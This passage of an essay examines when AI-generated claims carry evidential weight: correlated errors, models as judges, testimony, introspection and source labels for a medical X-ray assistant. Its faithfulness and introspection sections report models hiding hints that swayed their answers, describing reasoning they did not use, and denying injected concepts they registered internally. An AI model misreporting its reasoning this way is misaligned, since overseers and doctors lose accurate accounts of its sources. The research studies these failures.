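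Romanchuk and Bondar could accept all this and keep their definition of warrant. The observation would be that the model produced a certain output, not that the patient has an opacity, and the measured error rates would give the rule for turning that output into a probability. But they would have to drop the rule in their sample code that a generated claim is always weak, and accept that better models help. A model with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.89.

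A claim can keep or even gain warrant when it passes through a model. Whether it does depends on the model's error rates and on whether the model's errors are independent of those already in the chain.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies can make the same errors, so their opinions may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, most of them now old. In one dataset of 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.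 More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

The comparison with 33% exaggerates the problem if one wrong option is especially tempting, because even unrelated models would then tend to choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how often each pair of models would agree by chance, based on the other models' wrong answers. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more errors than this predicted. They averaged about 0.14 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (always failing together with the same answer).

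This average was almost the same whether two models' answers to open-ended questions were close in meaning or further apart. The researchers therefore looked for shared patterns in the text by measuring how much better a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. After they corrected for the characters each model used, the pairs with the most in common scored 0.17 for shared errors, and the pairs with the least in common scored 0.09. The researchers haven't tested whether combining dissimilar models makes a group more accurate.

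Researchers often describe a panel of models by its effective number of independent members:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, every model counts fully, and if r is 1, the whole panel counts as one model. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ r. The effective number summarises how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

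In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better. The last three rows use the same 400 pairs of responses.

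| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier models and the five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

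Kohli's best single model was right 71.8% of the time, so the other eight added almost nothing. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of this quality would be right in 99.99% of such cases. At this level of correlation, adding more models could not raise the effective number of independent models above about 2.6.

A more independent panel can be less accurate. In the last two rows, the mixed panel has nearly three times the effective number of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel, but its majority is right slightly less often.

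Those three frontier models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and each of three models independently errs on 4% of the pairs. Each model would seem to be right about 92% of the time, roughly as observed. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, because all three would usually be marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the key made little difference to their main panel of small models, but those models made far more errors of their own. Kohli's key records the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so a model that departs from it isn't always mistaken.

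### Can a vote settle it?

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help. But the vote beat the 15 models' average of about 75%, so it would help someone who didn't know in advance which model was best.

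At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so this result doesn't support the researchers' inference that the models collectively "know" the answers.

Agreement between models can still be very good evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested using the consensus of several models to choose among 12 solutions generated by Qwen3-235B. This beat the other practical selection methods, including verifiers trained for the purpose, and on one set of competition mathematics problems it did as well as a perfect selector. The paper attributes this to differences between the models' errors. The type of question may also matter. A mistake in mathematics can lead to many different wrong numbers, so two models that reach the same number are probably right. When models judge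 which of two responses is better, only one wrong answer is possible, so two models that are both wrong necessarily agree.

### Models as judges of other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, which makes shared errors hard to detect. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key, so a mistake both models made counted as correct, and a correct answer counted as a mistake if the judge had answered wrongly. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

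Adding judges can make a result seem more certain than it is. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of responses. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference between the two sets of responses (z = 2.03, where the usual threshold is 1.96), but a test that treated each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52). In one category of questions, the two methods disagreed in this way in 28% of the samples.

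Romanchuk and Bondar call the use of language models as judges structurally unsound when the software doesn't distinguish generated claims from observations. The measurements support the more modest conclusion that a judge's verdict is evidence if someone has compared the judge with answers obtained in another way. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples for this comparison. Using more judges of the same kind instead would be like Roxanne trying to check her fuel gauge by reading it again.

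### Taking an AI's word for it

At the end of the chain, someone reads the output and forms a belief. People usually learn from others by believing what they are told, and philosophers disagree about when this is justified. Reductionists think the hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, such as a record of telling the truth. Anti-reductionists think the hearer may trust the speaker unless there is a reason for doubt.

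DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), uses Elizabeth Fricker as an example of a reductionist. Fricker thinks a hearer should judge whether the speaker is sincere and competent. If a friend claims to have seen a flying saucer, we naturally wonder whether she is joking, mistaken or right. A language model's competence can be tested, but it isn't clear what it would mean for the model to be sincere.

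DuVall's thesis concludes that language models can be credible experts in limited circumstances but not credible ordinary testifiers, so their say-so alone doesn't justify a belief. Its introduction is milder and allows trusting what they say if the hearer does a lot of work to check it.

Many theories also require a testifier to have beliefs, intentions or responsibility for what they tell others, which would probably exclude current models. Jennifer Lackey's theory is less restrictive because it requires the statement to be reliable but doesn't require the speaker to know that it is true.

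Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, suggests asking how the reader treats the output instead of what the machine is. A reader who believes exactly what a sentence states is treating the AI as a testifier, while one who uses the sentence as a sign of something else is treating it as an instrument. The same person can do both with the same system.

A reader who treats an AI as a testifier depends on its reliability and on her own ability to reject false statements. Iizuka gives the example of an AI that is right 60% of the time and a reader who can tell true statements from false ones 90% of the time. If she believes only what seems true to her, the share of her beliefs that are true is

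0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93.

Most of the improvement comes from the reader's own judgment. A patient who can judge a statement about her X-ray no better than chance would remain at 60%. Iizuka also points out that nobody knows how well people's usual ways of spotting falsehoods work on AI, since its false statements may not show the same signs as a person's.

### Using an AI as an instrument

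A clock that is always ten minutes fast is never right, but someone who knows this can use it to tell the time. An instrument needs to be stable, meaning that its output depends on the world in a constant way. Iizuka adds that the user must have good reason to believe the instrument is stable, and must have a reliable way of turning its output into a belief. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often mistranslated technical terms from epistemology into Japanese. A reader who has learned which errors it tends to make can replace the wrong terms and still use the translation.

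MedGemma's reports of atelectasis can be useful in the same way. If 30% of a hospital's patients have the condition and the published error rates apply there, a positive report raises the probability that a patient has it from 30% to 37%, so positive reports taken at face value would be wrong more often than right. If MedGemma does not report atelectasis, the probability falls to about 6%. A radiologist who treats the model as an instrument can therefore learn more from a negative result than from a positive one.

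As Iizuka notes, it would be disrespectful to treat a person like this, and few people would tolerate being asked the same question in a hundred slightly different ways. Users can freely question an AI system this way and share what they find. But its behavior may be less stable than a clock's, since it can change with the prompt or with an update.

### Computational reliabilism and opacity

Few readers can measure error rates themselves, so they depend on other people's tests. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018 to explain when scientists may trust a computer simulation, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied it to medical AI. On this view, people can be justified in believing a system's results without being able to follow how it reached them, if there is good evidence that the system is reliable. The evidence can come from four sources:

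- **Verification and validation.** Developers check that the program does what they intended and that its results match the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Testers check whether the results survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different exposure.
- **Past use.** Similar systems have succeeded or failed in known ways.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists built the system and can judge whether its results are plausible.

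The main objection is that AI systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can survey all the steps that matter to a result. A good test record shows how a system did on past cases, but if nobody can follow its steps, it is hard to tell whether it succeeded for a reason that also applies to the present patient. The text-only model, for example, beat radiologists on questions about X-rays without being able to see the images.

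Defenders can reasonably reply that justified trust doesn't always require transparency. Opacity is common in medicine, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked. A program that explains an AI's decisions doesn't remove the need for trust, because someone has to show that its explanations are accurate. But an ordinary accuracy score may still not be enough. The less anyone can inspect a system, the more important it is that its tests include cases that would expose a shortcut, such as swapped or missing films.

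What the reader has to check depends on how she uses the output:

| What the reader relies on | What she must check |
|---|---|
| The sentence at face value | How often the system is right about this kind of claim, whether she could recognise a false one, and whether any source it cites exists and supports it |
| The output as an instrument reading | The hit and false alarm rates for this finding, whether they come from similar patients, and whether the model or prompt has changed since |
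| Other people's tests of the system | Where the correct answers came from, which cases the testers left out, and whether the tests could have exposed a shortcut |

Checking citations matters because models can get many of them wrong. In the test of Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong norms or didn't exist.

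The reader also has to know what she has already taken into account. Ben's doctor learned nothing new from the report, because it came from the doctor's own request. A second doctor who has not seen the request could learn something from the report. But if she then phones the first doctor and hears that he also suspects an opacity, she should not count his suspicion as independent confirmation.

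## Can a system label what it observed, inferred and knows?

The second doctor could avoid counting her colleague's suspicion twice if Ben's report stated that the opacity's location came from the request form. In some languages, speakers have to indicate the source of their information whenever they make a statement.

### Two human systems of labels

In Tariana, a language of the north-west Amazon, the verb ending shows how the speaker found something out. Someone who says that José has played football must choose one of five endings:

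- *-ka*: the speaker saw it.
- *-mahka*: the speaker heard it.
- *-nihka*: the speaker infers it from something visible, such as muddy boots.
- *-sika*: the speaker assumes it from what they already know, for example that José plays every Sunday.
- *-pidaka*: someone told the speaker.

Some languages have verb endings that show how the speaker knows something, which linguists call evidentiality. One ending can mark a conclusion based on present evidence, and another a conclusion based on general expectation. The word "probably" in an X-ray report doesn't show which kind of conclusion it is. A speaker can choose the wrong ending, and even the right one doesn't guarantee that the statement is true.

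Indian philosophers have long sorted knowledge by the means of gaining it, called a *pramana*, though their schools disagree about how many there are. The Charvaka school accepted only perception, and Buddhist philosophers added inference. The Nyaya school accepts four: perception, inference, comparison and testimony. Comparison allows a traveller to recognise an unfamiliar animal because someone has told her that it resembles a cow. Some schools also accept non-perception, as when a person knows that there is no jug in the room because she sees none. The X-ray finding "No fluid around the lungs" is knowledge of this kind, and it is well founded only if fluid would have shown up on the image.

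A pramana has to produce true results. If someone's eyes mislead her, these philosophers say that she had only the semblance of a pramana. By that standard, labelling a statement "perceived" implies that it is true. Software can't guarantee this, so a label in an AI report should give only the statement's source.

Nyaya philosophers also set out how a person should present an inference to others. Their standard example has five steps:

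1. **Thesis.** There is fire on the hill.
2. **Reason.** There is smoke on the hill.
3. **Rule and example.** Wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen.
4. **Application.** The hill has smoke of this kind.
5. **Conclusion.** Therefore there is fire on the hill.

The rule in the third step must hold without exception, and the example ties it to something people have observed. Smoke can't be inferred from fire in the same way, because red-hot iron has fire without smoke. The fourth step fails if the "smoke" is really mist. An assistant that argued in this form from an opacity to pneumonia would have to write "Wherever there is an opacity there is pneumonia", which any radiologist could reject because fluid and tumours also cause opacities.

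### Do models mention what influenced them?

A language model can easily put "I saw" or "I inferred" in front of a sentence. To test whether it reports its sources correctly, researchers introduce an influence they control. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

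In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

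These rates depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the range from 40% to 90% is too wide for the choice of method to explain.

Reasoning models produce a "thinking" text before the answer, and users often don't read it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the thinking text with the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models.

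| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who reads only the answer would therefore learn about the hint in about a third of cases. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns a hint.

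Mentioning a hint is also an imperfect measure of honesty about it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025), which used three small Llama and Gemma models, points out that a model may mention a hint only while checking its final answer, although the hint played no part in its reasoning. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might remind the model of a relevant fact from which it then reasons correctly, so its explanation would be accurate but incomplete. This is a reasonable defence of the model's reasoning, but a source label has to be complete. Ben's second doctor needs to know that the request suggested the location, even if the rest of the report's explanation is accurate.

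A model can also describe a method that it didn't use. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the sum's approximate size and another that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It probably learned that explanation from texts about how people add.

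### Introspection experiments

Despite these failures, models may still have some access to their internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the states directly. To find a pattern for "all caps", for example, he recorded a model's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations during another conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

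Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the Claude models he tested. They detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection had a suitable strength and was in a suitable layer. Lindsey requires four things of a report before he counts it as introspection:

- **Accuracy.** The description is correct.
- **Grounding.** It would have been different if the internal state had been different.
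- **Internality.** The model didn't work it out by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in this state before it says so.

The radiologist tests for grounding when she swaps the film, but here the researcher changes an internal state instead of an input. The fourth requirement is meant to exclude a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then adds "love" only because the injection made that word likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) addresses the same problem with scoring rules that require the model to mention noticing a thought before it names the concept or at the same time. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet the fourth requirement. He also warns that other details in their replies, such as a thought seeming "overly intense", may be invented.

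Two of Lindsey's other experiments come closer to source labelling. In one, models had to copy out a sentence and name a concept that he had injected while they were processing it. All of them did this well above chance, so they could to some extent keep the text apart from the injected concept. In the other, he started the model's reply with an out-of-place word, "bread". When he asked about it afterwards, Opus 4.1 called it an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer evidently depended on an earlier internal state, and changing that state made it claim to have intended a word that Lindsey had written.

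Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model can register an injected concept and still deny it. They injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed an early part of a conversation, and asked about them later. The model normally denied any injection, but the words its intermediate layers favoured showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The document also increased the information in the model's answers about which of nine concepts it had received, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give 3.17 bits.

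A denial from this model is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. None of these experiments asked a model whether a statement about a picture came from the picture, but a 20% detection rate under favourable conditions is far too low for a hospital to let the X-ray assistant decide which of its sentences to label "seen on the film".

### Belief, knowledge and fact

A report may also have to record what somebody believes. A doctor may need to know that a patient believes antibiotics cured her last cold, even though antibiotics don't work against colds. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can keep facts, beliefs and knowledge apart. Co-author James Zou describes a typical failure in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then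 asks what fraction he believes people use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10%".

In the published version of the study, 24 models were tested on 13,000 questions. Haya Coll, a computational linguist who commented on the study, lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 among them. None of these three is current. The averages below come from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), where "newer" means GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

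| | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Reduction when the user's own belief ("I believe that…") is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Reduction when someone else's belief ("Mary believes that…") is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about users' own beliefs was 98.2% when the beliefs were true and 64.4% when they were false, according to NDTV's *Stanford study claims AI chatbots struggle to distinguish between beliefs and facts*.

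Newer models handle Mary's false beliefs almost as well as her true ones (last row), so they are unlikely to be simply confusing belief with fact. More plausibly, they learned in training to correct a user who makes a mistake. If so, a hospital could avoid much of the problem by writing "The patient believes that…" in the prompt instead of passing on the patient's message in the first person. The hospital would have to test this, since the published averages don't cover medical records.

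The study also concludes that most models lack a robust grasp of the fact that only true things can be known. A model that treats the label "known" as a stronger form of "probably" will attach it to claims that later turn out to be false.

### Labels learned in training

Developers could train a model to sort its own statements. In Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, the scheme comes from Nyaya philosophy. The model has to write six sections for each problem:

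1. It states what is in doubt.
2. It sorts its evidence into perception, inference, comparison and testimony.
3. It argues in the five Nyaya steps.
4. It assumes the opposite of its conclusion and looks for a contradiction.
5. It checks for five kinds of fallacy.
6. It marks the result as "Definitive Knowledge" or "Hypothesis Requiring Verification".

Sathish fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 55 logic problems solved in this form, 44 for training and 11 for validation. In a typical problem, three people each own a different pet, and the model has to work out who owns which. Training took 17 minutes and cost about 70 cents. On ten test problems, four outputs followed the format, but Sathish reports that all ten answers were right and concludes that the model learned the content of the method better than its form.

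The perfect score is doubtful because it probably covers only the four outputs that the software could read. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 100%, which the standard Wilson formula gives for four correct answers out of four. Ten out of ten would give 72% to 100%. The paper's breakdown by type of problem also adds up to only four correct answers out of ten. In a direct comparison, the original model and the fine-tuned one both got 40% right. That comparison is uninformative too, because the test cut the outputs off after 256 tokens and a full answer takes about 3,200.

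Nobody scored whether the labels were right. Sathish planned to have GPT-4 or Claude judge, among other things, whether the "perception" section contained only observations, but did not run this evaluation. The study shows that a small model can learn to produce most of the headings after very little training. It does not show whether the model puts the right statements under them, or whether statements under "Definitive Knowledge" are correct more often than those under "Hypothesis".

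In these problems, a "perception" is a fact stated in the problem's text. Sathish points out that a program can therefore check each listed perception by searching for it in that text. If the model infers that Alice has the fish but lists this as a perception, the search won't find it. The search would also reject a correct paraphrase. The X-ray assistant's most important observation can't be checked this way because there is no text to compare it with.

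### Labels attached to a signal

One network could process sensory input while a second receives the first network's activations and outputs the probability that they represent the world correctly. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) calls this probability an "epistemic tag". The paper proposes the design as part of a theory of what a machine would need to be sentient, but the design doesn't depend on that theory. Developers could train the second network by comparing data from different senses, for instance by checking a sound against a camera image. For X-rays, they could use later CT scans to teach it which apparent opacities were skin folds.

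The tag would reach the rest of the system as a number, so it wouldn't depend on how the language model describes its own certainty. Demin and colleagues have sketched the system but not built it, and their formula for using the tag needs repair. It multiplies the score of every interpretation of a signal by the same tag and picks the highest result, so any tag above zero leaves the winner unchanged. If "opacity" scores 0.6 and "skin fold" scores 0.4, a tag of 0.2 reduces the scores to 0.12 and 0.08, and "opacity" still wins. The tag could make a difference if each interpretation had its own, or if the system withheld its conclusion whenever the tag fell below a threshold. Demin and colleagues mention a threshold elsewhere in the paper.

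An epistemic tag rates how reliable a signal is, but doesn't record where a statement came from. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) also considers the source. Because recall, deduction and guesswork look the same in a model's text, the paper proposes an "epistemic control loop" that would monitor the model while it writes for signs of instability, such as disagreement between repeated samples, and change how it continues. The paper describes these signals as hypothesised and not fully validated, and leaves the technical design to a later paper.

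Their claim that models have no means of regulating themselves in this way is too strong, because the features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma influence whether those models answer. A control loop based on instability would also miss errors that a model repeats every time. And a stable answer could come from the film, a document or the weights, so measuring stability can't replace a record of the source.

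### Records kept by the program

The software around a model can record some sources without relying on the model. It handles the files, database queries and prompt text, so it can log them before the model writes anything. It can also compute a hash of the film, a short code that would almost certainly change if the file did. The log then shows exactly which file the model received, but not whether the technician photographed the right patient.

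Quotations are almost as easy to check, because the program can search for the quoted words in the document. But an exact match can mislead. If a radiologist wrote "There is no evidence of pneumonia", the quotation "evidence of pneumonia" would match her report. The program should require whole sentences or show the reader the text around the quotation. A match also doesn't show that the document is right or that the model relied on the quoted passage. Checking whether the model relied on it requires an ablation test such as ContextCite.

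If the model labels its own statements, "observed" is one more word it has generated. The program can instead assign the labels, reserving the stronger ones for statements that match one of its records and marking everything else as the model's claim. This is stricter than labelling tools by class, which Romanchuk and Bondar suggest, because each statement has to match a record.

### The X-ray report with labels

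Here is how Anna's report might look. The details are invented.

| | Statement | Label | What a program can verify | What rests on the model's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chest film arrived at 10:42. | Registered | The log entry, the hash and the patient number in the file | Nothing |
| 2 | The request says: "Cough and fever for five days." | Reported by the doctor | The sentence is in the request | Nothing |
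| 3 | C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, is 120 mg/L. | Laboratory record | The value, date and patient match the database | Nothing |
| 4 | There is an opacity in the left lower lung. | Model's reading of the film | The model received the film, and the statement disappeared when the program substituted a clear one | That Anna's film shows an opacity |
| 5 | An opacity with fever and a high C-reactive protein usually means pneumonia. | Recalled by the model | Nothing, unless an approved guideline contains the same statement | That the rule is correct, and that it came from training |
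| 6 | Anna probably has pneumonia. | Inferred from 2, 3, 4 and 5 | The report contains all four premises | That they support the conclusion, and that the model used them |
| 7 | It is known that Anna has pneumonia. | Withheld | Whether a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis | Not applicable |

The first three statements can still be wrong about Anna. She may have misremembered when the fever began, or the laboratory may have mixed up two samples. But these mistakes don't come from the model, and a doctor can see from the label whom to ask.

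Readers would most like to see statement 4 labelled "observed". The program can't justify that label, but the substitution test does distinguish Anna's report from Ben's, and the program could change the label in Ben's to "not shown to depend on the film". The hospital could also print the assistant's measured error rates beside the statement.

The label on statement 6 lists the reasons the model gave, but the experiments with hints suggest that these may not be the ones that influenced it. The program can test this by removing the laboratory value or the request and asking the model again. Even if the model did use all four premises, someone still has to judge whether they make pneumonia probable. Statement 5 makes that easier because it sets out the rule as a separate claim, as the third Nyaya step requires. A Nyaya philosopher would not have accepted a rule that holds only "usually", but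 such a rule is suitable here because the conclusion is only that pneumonia is probable.

No program can establish statement 7 by comparing records. It can record only which doctor confirmed the diagnosis, when, and on what evidence. If a CT scan later shows that the opacity was a skin fold, the program can use the list of premises to find statement 6 and any prescription based on it, and alert the doctor who signed.
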